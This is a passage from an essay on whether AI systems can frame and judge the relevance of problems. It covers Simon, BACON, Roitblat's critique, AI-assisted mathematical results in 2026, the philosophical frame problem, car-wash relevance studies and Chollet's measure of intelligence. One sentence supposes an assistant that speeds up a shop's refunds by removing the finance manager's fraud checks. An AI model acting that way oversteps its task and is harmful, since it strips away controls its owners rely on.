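This criticism of GPS assumes a clear difference between problems that are ready for a program and problems that aren't. In a 1973 article, Simon denies that there is one. He lists six conditions that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for success, and the solver must be able to represent every state, every move and everything it might learn along the way. The solver must also represent the outside world accurately, and all of this must take a practical amount of computation. Hardly any problem meets all six conditions, and Simon shows that even the two standard examples, proving theorems and playing chess, do not.

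Proving a theorem in formal logic has a definite test, because a program can check a proposed proof. But a good mathematician may borrow an idea from another proof, or step outside the formal system and reason about it, and nobody can list all such resources in advance. Simon noted that the theorem-proving programs of his day usually failed on hard theorems. He suggested that they lacked ingenuity, which generally means going beyond the representation one started with. In chess, the best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program chooses the move it estimates to be best. The opponent then does something the estimate didn't account for. Choosing a single move may be a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game involves repeatedly redefining the problem.

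Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He wrote that it was not much of an exaggeration to say that all problems are ill-structured until somebody formalises them for a solver. But he thought a program could do the formalising too, and used the example of an architect to explain how, so his claim supports the critics less than it seems to.

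A client who wants a house tells the architect a few facts, such as the size of the family and the budget. This leaves almost everything open, including what would make the house a good one. The architect divides the house into parts, and each part brings knowledge to mind. Thinking about the heating, for example, brings up a target temperature, the coldest weather to expect and a choice of fuels. At any moment the architect is working on a small problem with a fairly clear goal, although nobody stated the whole problem clearly. Simon argued that a program could do the same if it combined something like GPS with a very large memory that kept adding relevant goals and constraints as the work went on. Earlier programs had almost no such memory. Language models do, so if Simon was right, they have the main component that GPS lacked.

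In Simon's architect example, how much the client has to frame also depends on whom the client hires. Simon remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less the client is expected to provide the constraints. In large projects, no single person frames the problem. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which the First Sea Lord named some desired features and about fourteen departments then added their own, often conflicting, requirements.

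Simon also answered people who said that the "real" problem solving was over by the time a program got to work. He and Newell had pointed out that, if this were true, someone who did a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the framing would carry over to the rest. Yet the later exercises on a page of algebra can still be hard. This refutes the claim that framing is *all* of the work, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that framing is most of it. Simon himself granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. The argument also reveals little about a solver that is supposed to be general, since the problems it meets may have little in common.

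### The charge of ready-made representations

Simon later worked with Pat Langley and others on BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws by looking for patterns in columns of numbers. If two quantities rose together, BACON divided one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. It stopped when it found a combination that stayed constant. The figures below show how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit it, P.

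| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

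Kepler needed more than twenty years to find his third law. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) thought the program BACON found it so easily because people had selected and arranged its data with the benefit of hindsight. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, and nobody had told him to compare distance and period. Chalmers and his colleagues made the same complaint about programs that find analogies, whose developers typically wrote out both situations by hand in a form that brought out the similarity.

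Chalmers and his co-authors argue that perceiving a situation can't be separated from thinking about it, even in principle, because people keep changing how they see a problem while they work on it. They therefore reject the defence that another module could prepare the representation and pass it on. If they are right, a system that leaves framing to its user lacks an ability it needs throughout its work on a problem, and the user can't fully make up for this by framing the problem in advance.

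John Hayes and Simon had partly answered this objection years before anyone made it. Their program UNDERSTAND, from the early 1970s, read a puzzle's instructions in ordinary English, identified the objects and permitted moves, and produced a description that a solver like GPS could use. Simon wrote in 1973 that it carried out the main steps in turning simple ill-structured problems into well-structured ones. This was an advance, although whoever writes a puzzle's instructions has usually already left out everything irrelevant.

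Hayes and Simon's experiments with people, however, support the critics. They disguised the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, as stories about monsters holding globes. In one version the monsters passed the globes to one another, and in another they changed the globes' sizes. The two versions had the same states and corresponding moves, but people took about twice as long to solve the one with changing sizes. GPS would have solved both equally easily once somebody had translated them. Much of the difficulty for people therefore came from how they represented the problem, a step GPS never had to do.

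The builders of the analogy programs replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998). They pointed out that their matching program, SME, often received descriptions that other programs had written for other purposes, and that these contained irrelevant and misleading material along with the relevant facts. They also described PHINEAS, a larger system that included SME. When PHINEAS received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water, it had no theory of heat to explain what happened. It searched its memory for similar behaviour, found a case of liquid flowing until two pressures were equal, and used this as the model for a new process, in effect heat flow. PHINEAS had built a new representation itself, but it started from a description of the brick that happened to be in suitable terms.

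Forbus and colleagues accept that programs alternate between building a representation and using it, but they deny that this makes the two processes inseparable. They seem to have the stronger argument, since PHINEAS alternated between them and its designers could still study each separately. Later work also started closer to raw data. Evans (2021), for example, combined a program that constructs explicit theories with a neural network that could process unprepared input.

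Language models have made the original charge out of date, because people no longer have to translate a problem into objects and operators before a machine can work on it. The shop owner can ask about late refunds in ordinary language. But people still often decide what the problem is, as the owner did by looking at the business and deciding that the refunds were what was wrong.

### Roitblat's "anthropogenic debt"

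Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that people still do nearly everything. He says that current and foreseeable models carry an "anthropogenic debt", meaning all the human contributions to their success that a truly general system would have to make for itself. He lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the neural network, the way of representing words as numbers, the selection of problems to solve, and the prompt. He lists only one for the machine, which is adjusting its parameters by gradient descent (changing them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error). He compares crediting such a system with intelligence to crediting someone with running a marathon when they drove to within a few feet of the end and walked across the line.

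Roitblat's best example involves Bongard problems. Each of these shows two groups of six simple drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in one group have in common that those in the other lack. The feature could be almost anything. A researcher named Kharagorgiev first trained a neural network on a million images composed of 24 basic kinds of shape, then got it to do fairly well on a simplified version of the problems, in which it only had to choose which of two drawings belonged with a group. Roitblat says that most of the intelligence in this system was Kharagorgiev's, and it is hard to disagree, because the simplified version replaced an open question with a multiple-choice one.

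The two lists are much less convincing, because they mix what developers supply once with what users supply each time. Developers choose the number of layers before they release a model, and the model uses the same layers whether the task involves refunds, sonnets or prime numbers. That choice gives the model no information about why a particular shop's refunds are late. Of the seventeen entries, only the choice of problem, the prompt and a few settings are likely to come from the user. Roitblat could have added the harness, which people sometimes build by hand for a single task. Newell and Simon's old reply works well here. If designing the network were the real problem solving, every question anyone put to the finished model would be easy.

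The machine's list is also incomplete. Gradient descent happens during training, so the list omits everything the model does while working on a user's problem, such as trying an approach, finding that it fails and trying another. An account of a surgeon's contribution to an operation would have the same gap if it covered only how medical school strengthened certain connections in her brain.

People also rely on others' work to frame problems. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations and Copernicus's arrangement of the planets. Roitblat cites Einstein's E = mc² to show how much harder it is to formulate an equation than to solve one, but Einstein had teachers, and other physicists supplied most of his materials. Roitblat could reply that humanity as a whole had no teacher and so did this work itself. This is true, and it fits the standard he takes from a 1958 article by Simon and Newell,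 who predicted machines that would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. No individual has ever met that standard. It may be a reasonable definition of AGI, but it is too strict a test for a general-purpose problem solver if a human consultant is to count as one.

Besides the developers' contribution, a system relies on a smaller contribution from users each time they use it, and Roitblat has evidence that this can matter. He discusses a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could consult the same model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the doctors had no special skill at prompting and wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the difference between these two uses of the model came from the quality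 of the prompts. This is plausible, and it means the phrase "standalone performance" was misleading. But a prompt that suits a whole series of cases doesn't contain the diagnosis of any of them.

### Insight problems

Roitblat also makes a testable claim. He says that unless people have already published the answer, models cannot solve "insight problems", which can be solved only by finding a new way of looking at them.

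His main example is the mutilated checkerboard. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, will cover it exactly. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. One approach is to try every arrangement, but there are nearly 13 million ways to cover even the full board. It is much quicker to notice that a domino always covers one red square and one black one. The opposite corners are the same colour, say red, so the cut board has 32 black squares and only 30 red ones, and no arrangement can work. The same reasoning applies to a board of any even size, whereas trying every arrangement gives an answer for only one board.

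The right framing solves almost all of this problem, because thinking of the colours replaces what may be millions of possibilities with one subtraction. Roitblat borrows an image from Craig Kaplan and Simon, who compared such problems to hunting for a diamond in a dark room, where the hunter can keep groping across the floor or look for the light switch. In Roitblat's view, a current model can use either approach if its designers built it in, but can't switch to one they did not provide. It can report the colouring argument because people have written about it on the web.

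Roitblat is right that a correct answer to a familiar puzzle doesn't show whether the system reasoned its way there or memorised a published solution. But this objection, like Tim Maudlin's look-up table, doesn't apply when the system can't have stored the answer. Unsolved problems in mathematics are therefore a good test of his claim, and AI systems solved several of them in 2026.

### Who did what in the mathematics of 2026

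Levent Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis as the problem to solve. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that soon after he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that solving it was his dream. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely linked to the primes, has a real part of exactly one half, apart from some "trivial" ones.

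Alpöge also seems to have provided the main approach, according to the four-page statement he released with the proof. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar result in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The required length was the square root of a quantity X in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

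CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, with Alpöge setting the direction and Claude doing much of the technical work. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". A machine-drafted version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

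Computers did most of the checking. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the organisation that develops Lean ran the check and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the result. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to make sure that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. This check on the specification matters in practice. CzechCrunch mentions that reviewers had recently found faults of this general kind in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

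Alpöge's share of the work was large. He picked the target and found the replacement for Stepanov's technique, which seems to be the kind of insight Roitblat had in mind. A defender of Roitblat could say that Alpöge found the light switch. But the marathon comparison no longer fits, because much of the proof remained after Alpöge's idea, and Claude worked out parts of it that he could not yet follow. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, said he did not think any human had come close to finding this proof.

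An earlier result is harder to reconcile with Roitblat's view. In August, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of the zeros that have a real part of one half to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the vetting to 60 subagents. The mathematician James Maynard said that this line of work could never prove the hypothesis itself. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work, while another employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

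Claude abandoned 650 ideas, which is good evidence that it can change its approach. It also answered a question its users had not asked, whereas a less flexible solver would have kept failing at the task it was given. This counts as framing, but only a small amount, because mathematicians had been working on the share of zeros for decades and Claude did not have to invent the question.

The pattern varies in other cases. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* says that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Alpöge, who used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July. Several independent mathematicians verified it. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that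 the counterexample was very quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. Blind search is therefore a poor explanation of how the model found it.

The Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September gives more support to the critics. The official problem, about the equations of fluid flow, can be settled in several ways, some of which let a smooth outside force act on the fluid. Scientific American reported that the AI system used an approach of this type that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed. The two mathematicians had therefore made one of the most important framing decisions before the system began.

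People and AI systems divided the work differently again in two results from December. The first is a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper is five pages long, which suggests that the difficulty lay in having the right idea. The second result is a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind's AI agents produced the proof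 under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that computers checked the main theorems. Pagano's guidance could have been anything from choosing the case to supplying the key idea, so this proof is weaker evidence about who had the insight.

### Framing inside a question and framing the question

These results refute Roitblat's claim that models can't solve insight problems with no known answer. The invariant subspace and Jacobian counterexamples are the clearest cases, because the Riemann proof depended on an insight from Alpöge. The results also refute his suggestion that models can only paraphrase patterns from their training text, unless "paraphrase" is defined broadly enough to include settling questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Roitblat was writing about foreseeable models as well as those of early 2025, so he can't easily say that he meant only the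 older ones.

Simon's article shows that theorem proving is only partly well structured, so it can't be assumed to be the easiest kind of case for a machine. These problems had a stated goal and a test for success, but nobody knew which moves would help, and a solver who kept to the obvious representation would probably have failed. Deciding which moves are available is part of framing, and the machines did this part very well.

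Framing also includes deciding what the goal is and which facts matter, and mathematics offers much less evidence about these parts. People posed all of these problems and chose which ones the models should attempt. Everything relevant to a conjecture is already in its statement or in the published literature, whereas the answer to a workplace problem can depend on a rule that a finance manager made without announcing it.

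Roitblat's own examples of ill-structured problems are of this messier kind. He asks whether it is better to raise Venice or to put flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon, and whether to treat climate change mainly as a problem of removing carbon from the air or of emitting less. No agreed test would settle such questions, even after someone had acted on an answer. He grants that problems on this scale may be too much to expect of any model, but says ordinary people face smaller ones every day and a general intelligence should be able to handle those. The refunds are a fair example of these smaller problems, and a model's success with the zeta function is weak evidence of how it would do on them.

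The view is right about some problems and wrong about others. Thinking of the colours is nearly all of the work in the mutilated checkerboard problem, whereas nearly all of the work on the Riemann hypothesis came after somebody had stated it. The shop's refunds are closer to the checkerboard, because once somebody has noticed the break at £200 and learned about the finance manager's rule, only the decision about fraud is left. If much everyday work is like this, users who give a model a neatly framed problem are often doing most of the job. That doesn't show that the model couldn't have framed the problem itself.

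## The argument that programs cannot tell what is relevant

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that no program, however much engineers improve it, could work out for itself what matters in a problem. If they are right, users will always have to supply that context, and no AI system will be a general-purpose problem solver without them. The argument grew out of a small difficulty in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and called the frame problem.

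### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to state facts about the world as logical formulas, or axioms, so that a program could prove what its actions would achieve. In one example, they tried to prove that a person could start a conversation with somebody by looking up their number and dialling it. The proof failed because the axioms did not rule out the caller losing the telephone while looking up the number. They had to add an assumption that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number.

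The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses a smaller example, with one axiom for painting and one for moving. In words, they are:

- Once a robot has painted object x in colour c, the colour of x is c.
- Once a robot has moved object x to place p, the position of x is p.

Suppose that a red object is in the house, and a robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone can see that it ends up blue and in the garden. The axioms prove only that it is in the garden, because they leave open the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour. To close such gaps, someone has to write two more formulas, which researchers call frame axioms:

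- An object that had colour c before a robot moved it still has colour c afterwards.
- An object that was at place p before a robot painted it is still at p afterwards.

Two extra formulas are easy to add, but the number needed grows roughly as the number of actions times the number of properties. If a robot has 100 possible actions and tracks 500 properties, and each action changes just one property, its designers need 49,900 frame axioms.

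The obvious remedy is a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this, because adding facts never cancels a conclusion, and the robot must be able to drop the default when it learns that it moved the object into a pot of paint. Logicians therefore developed "non-monotonic" systems, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. In McCarthy's version, an event leaves an object's colour unchanged unless the event is abnormal with respect to colour. Another axiom lists painting as abnormal in this way, and the program assumes no abnormalities beyond those its facts imply. Researchers spent years on complications such as simultaneous actions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this version of the problem as more or less solved. It doesn't arise for language models, since nobody has to write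 axioms for them.

### McCarthy on context

Solving the logical problem did not make programs general, as McCarthy himself pointed out. He lectured on generality when he accepted the Turing Award in 1971, but did not manage to write up his thoughts satisfactorily until *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987), where he called the problem almost as unsolved as ever. He thought the key was a language for stating common-sense facts that any program could use, such as what happens when objects move and how buying and selling work.

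McCarthy could always think of a situation in which an axiom failed. The axiom that birds can fly fails for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet set in concrete. Defaults can handle these exceptions, but they help less with the meanings of words. Given the sentence "The book is on the table", a critic can ask how much may lie between the book and the table, or whether anything can be on a table in a spacecraft without gravity. An axiom that covered spacecraft would be too long for convenient use in a library, and the critic could probably find another case that it missed. McCarthy concluded that every axiom holds only within a context, and that there is no most general context in which someone could state the facts once and for all. By "context" he meant the background circumstances in which a sentence is true, not information that somebody gives a system.

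McCarthy proposed that programs should reason about contexts explicitly. A program would treat each sentence p in its memory as short for holds(p, C), meaning that p is true in context C. It could then accept that Watson is a doctor in the Sherlock Holmes stories and a baritone psychologist in an opera about the history of psychology. Facts would carry over from a general context to a narrower one unless somebody had stated an exception. McCarthy admitted that the proposal was "unpleasantly vague".

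If he was right about axioms, humans depend on context too. Even an expert on refunds has to know something about a shop before she can say whether eleven days is late. It remained unclear how a program could tell which circumstances it was in and which of its facts mattered in them.

### From bookkeeping to relevance

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for this larger question. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" manage to be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original problem, and McCarthy, in his notes *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem. But the two problems were close from the start, since Raphael's *The Frame Problem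 in Problem-Solving Systems* (1970) already described the difficulty as one of maintaining an appropriate "informational context" at each stage of solving a problem.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the best-known illustration in *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 had the bomb's location in its memory but didn't deduce that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore,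 until the bomb goes off.

R1 resembles an assistant that speeds up a shop's refunds by removing the finance manager's checks, and so lets fraud back in. R1's successors show why more reasoning isn't an adequate solution. A system that has to examine each irrelevant fact before dismissing it saves no time by dismissing it. Dennett pointed out that making a midnight snack depends on a vast number of such facts, including that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He offered no solution, but he didn't think the problem counted against AI in particular, because anyone who wants to explain how people think has to solve it. He credited AI researchers with discovering it.

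McCarthy also writes in his notes that someone who tells a robot relevant facts need not know much about how it works, whereas its designer must. On this view, a shop owner who mentions the finance manager's rule to a model is only an informant, and the model still has to work out what follows from the rule. That seems right, but an informant who mentions only the relevant facts has already separated them from the irrelevant ones, which R2D1 failed to do.

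Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that sorting the relevant from the irrelevant is hard because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot. If it is cleaning, the bare patch of shelf matters more. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. No list drawn up in advance would include everything that might matter. A run of fraudulent returns caused the late refunds, but the cause could have been a public holiday in the country where the payment company has its offices. A search engine can find every page that mentions bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but Fodor's puzzle is how a system could work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins. He considered this a fundamental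 barrier to explaining such thinking as computation.

Hubert Dreyfus drew a more radical conclusion from a similar difficulty. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the facts normally relevant to each. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. For that it would need a second description, listing the relevant signs of a party, and then a third for recognising when to use the second. He says programmers had escaped this regress only by building "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they decided beforehand which few features could matter.

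Dreyfus thought people escape this problem because they don't usually select relevant facts at all. A person leaving a room just goes out, without first classifying the door as a door and inferring that it opens. As people learn to get around a city, its streets come to look different to them, and when a response works badly, they learn to distinguish more finely between similar situations. He therefore had some sympathy for robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, such as Rodney Brooks's, but he complained that they responded only to a fixed set of features, which avoided the problem of changing relevance without solving it.

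This criticism was very effective against programs that stored facts and looked up rules, but its implications for neural networks are less clear. Dreyfus argued that experience gradually sharpens a person's responses without ever producing a list of rules, which sounds more like training a network than like Minsky's birthday party example. He would have added that a network has no body and no needs, and more recent critics have made needs central to the argument.

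### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to all algorithms and all living things. They call a world "small" if someone has fixed in advance what it contains and what can happen in it, so that every problem in it is well defined. A "large" world is open-ended and full of ambiguous clues. What matters in it also depends on who is acting. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but to the microscopic paramecium water is a syrup that it has to drill through, while the porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

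- An algorithm works only in a small world, which a programmer has framed for it.
- Living things act in a large world. Nobody can list in advance everything in it that might matter, and relevant things share no property by which a program could recognise them.
- To solve a problem in a large world, one must first pick out what is relevant, and so turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one.
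- An algorithm can't do this. It would need a set of possibilities to search, and choosing that set is a new problem of relevance that needs a search of its own, and so on without end.
- Living things, from bacteria to people, do it constantly.

They conclude that identifying what is relevant is not an algorithmic process, and that cognition is therefore not fundamentally computational. It also follows that no algorithm can frame problems on its own, so AI systems would always need human help.

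The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that an algorithm is confined to a small world. Herbert Simon would have agreed that most problems start out poorly structured and that somebody has to structure them, and nobody denies that animals cope with their surroundings. Even the regress depends on this claim, because the regress starts only if an algorithm must have a list of possibilities before it can do anything.

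Jaeger and colleagues regard the claim as true by definition, and in one sense it is, because every program has a fixed set of symbols and operations. In a language model, these are tokens and arithmetic. But the argument works only if the problems that a program can recognise are fixed as well, and this doesn't follow. The English alphabet has 26 letters, but this doesn't meaningfully limit what people can write about. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and improved a bound on the zeros of the zeta function instead, it was not choosing from a list of alternatives that a programmer had written.

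Jaeger and colleagues answer that the framing can be indirect and implicit, as it is in much machine learning. On that reading, a language model's small world is whatever its training text has prepared it for. But that text covers most subjects people have written about, so this world is not very small. The claim also becomes hard to test, because if a model solves a problem nobody foresaw, a defender can always reply that its training must have implicitly coded for the solution. One could say the same about people, whose evolution and upbringing prepared them for whatever they manage to do.

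The regress is also weaker than it looks. McCarthy's notes discuss a dialogue in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to justify a step of logic, and then to justify the justification. McCarthy thought Achilles should have replied that he takes the step because of the way he is built. The same reply works for relevance. An animal doesn't have to choose which features to consider before it reacts to some of them, and neither does a trained network, in which some words affect the output more than others. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert had made the related complaint that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. This is a little harsh, since a regress is at least an argument, but it is a fair warning against assuming that if we can't think of a rule, no program can do the task.

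Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance to mathematics. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and they suggest that a formal theory of relevance must be incomplete in a similar way. Even if they are right, a program can judge relevance well without a complete theory of it, just as computers prove theorems despite Gödel's result. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm could imitate the process of judging relevance, and deny only that it could capture all of it. A good enough imitation is sufficient for solving problems, since the shop's refunds would go out on time whether or not the system that found the fault had truly grasped what was relevant.

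Their other argument concerns goals. They say that things matter only to a being that wants something, and that only living things want anything, because only they have to keep themselves alive. An algorithm, they say, has only the purposes that people give it. Even if this is true, a goal that comes from someone else can still make facts relevant. The spoon in the cup matters to making tea, whoever wants the tea. A consultant can see that the break at £200 is important without having a personal stake in the shop's survival. The argument may show that a program needs someone to give it an ultimate aim, but Chen and colleagues concede this when they compare language models to an oracle that waits for questions.

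People also make mistakes about what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of novice chess players, who often miss the consequences of a move although all the information they need is on the board. Fodor replied, correctly, that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people decide where to stop looking, and that remains unexplained. But engineers can build something that works before anyone can explain it, so the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that a program can't tell what is relevant.

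### The car wash

*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, makes a simpler version of the argument, describing people as sensitive to context and machines as context-free. It argues partly that a neural network can't adapt to a new situation because its internal rules stay fixed after training. Language models have undermined that reasoning. Their weights also stay fixed, but they respond quite differently depending on the text they are given. A model that reads about a robot, a wagon, a battery and a bomb can mention the bomb without first proving anything about the colour of the walls.

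AI assistants can still miss things that a child would notice. Heejin Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces one example to a post on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. The user who posted it wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. Many people who discussed the post online saw the error as another case of the frame problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to "salience bias", in which a conspicuous detail like the 50 metres draws attention away from an unstated requirement.

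Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes more carefully in *The Model Says Walk*. They noticed that a model could get the question right by favouring driving in general, without accounting for where the car has to be. So they wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp". A hidden requirement applies in only one version of each pair (a couch is too heavy to carry). A model that responds to the requirement should choose the more demanding option in that version and the easier one in the other. The researchers tested ten models, all of which predate GPT-6 Astra, and compared them with human raters. The table shows four of the ten models.

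| | Chose the demanding option when it was necessary | Chose it when it was unnecessary | Difference (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best model did about as well as the people, although the people's scores are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Most of the models' mistakes came from applying a requirement that wasn't there. But they did worst on cases like the car wash, where some object has to be present. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

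Li and colleagues also examined the output probabilities of seven models that make them available for anyone to inspect. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A person who understands the problem will drive at any distance. In every one of these models, the preference for walking faded as the distance grew, much as it did when the destination was a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the balance towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and driving to a distant one. A system that judges relevance without a proof procedure never gets stuck like R2D1, but it can treat a strict requirement as one consideration that others may outweigh.

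Extra information can make this worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a set of reasoning instructions called STAR produced the right answer every time in a 10-line prompt, but only 0 to 30% of the time in a working product's 60-line prompt. A user who supplies more context may therefore distract the model more.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* treats the frame problem as still present in language models. Li and colleagues mention it only in passing, but conclude that leading models have not solved the car-wash problem. Oka (2025), by contrast, thinks some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to deal with the frame problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka told 13 models about ten things going on in a city, including mimosa in bloom and a building close to collapse, and asked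 which of them affected the route to the library. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average of 53.6 points out of 60. But GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, marked all the answers, including its own, and a single scenario is limited evidence.

The failures are weak evidence for a limit in principle. They vary greatly between models, and the best model roughly matched the human raters, which is hard to explain if no program can pick out what is relevant. But the successes don't refute Jaeger and colleagues either, because both tests used fairly small worlds. Oka listed the ten facts to sort, and Li and colleagues offered two options. A model asked to find out why a shop's refunds are late would have to decide for itself which records to open and which explanations to consider.

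## The view that a general system must learn what it has not been told

Some researchers accept that an AI system may start a job without context, but they think a general one must be able to acquire what it needs and keep it. They judge it as a shop owner might judge a new bookkeeper, who knows almost nothing about the shop at first but is expected to need less explanation every week. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, formalized this view mathematically in 2019. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel popularized it in 2025, after failing to get language models to do his editors' work.

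### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. People have to learn chess, so those who play it well must be good at learning and could probably have learned something else instead. A chess program may owe its skill to knowledge its programmers built in, or to millions of practice games, and be unable to learn anything else. Developers can use either method to give a system as much skill as they like. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has seen.

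In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

score = value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Its intelligence is the average of these scores over all the tasks in the range. The terms mean:

- Value: how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- Skill: how well the system ends up doing it.
- Difficulty: how much the simplest method that worked in training has to change before it works in the test, from 0 to 1.
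- Priors: how much of the solution the system already contained at the start, from 0 to 1.
- Experience: how much relevant new information it received while learning, on the same scale.

Chollet measures the last three by the lengths of computer programs. Priors of 0.4 mean the system starts with 40% of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. The simplified version also assumes that the system learns from one fixed series of examples. The full formula covers every series that would bring the system to the required skill and weights each by its probability, so a system that learns the task only half the time gets about half the score.

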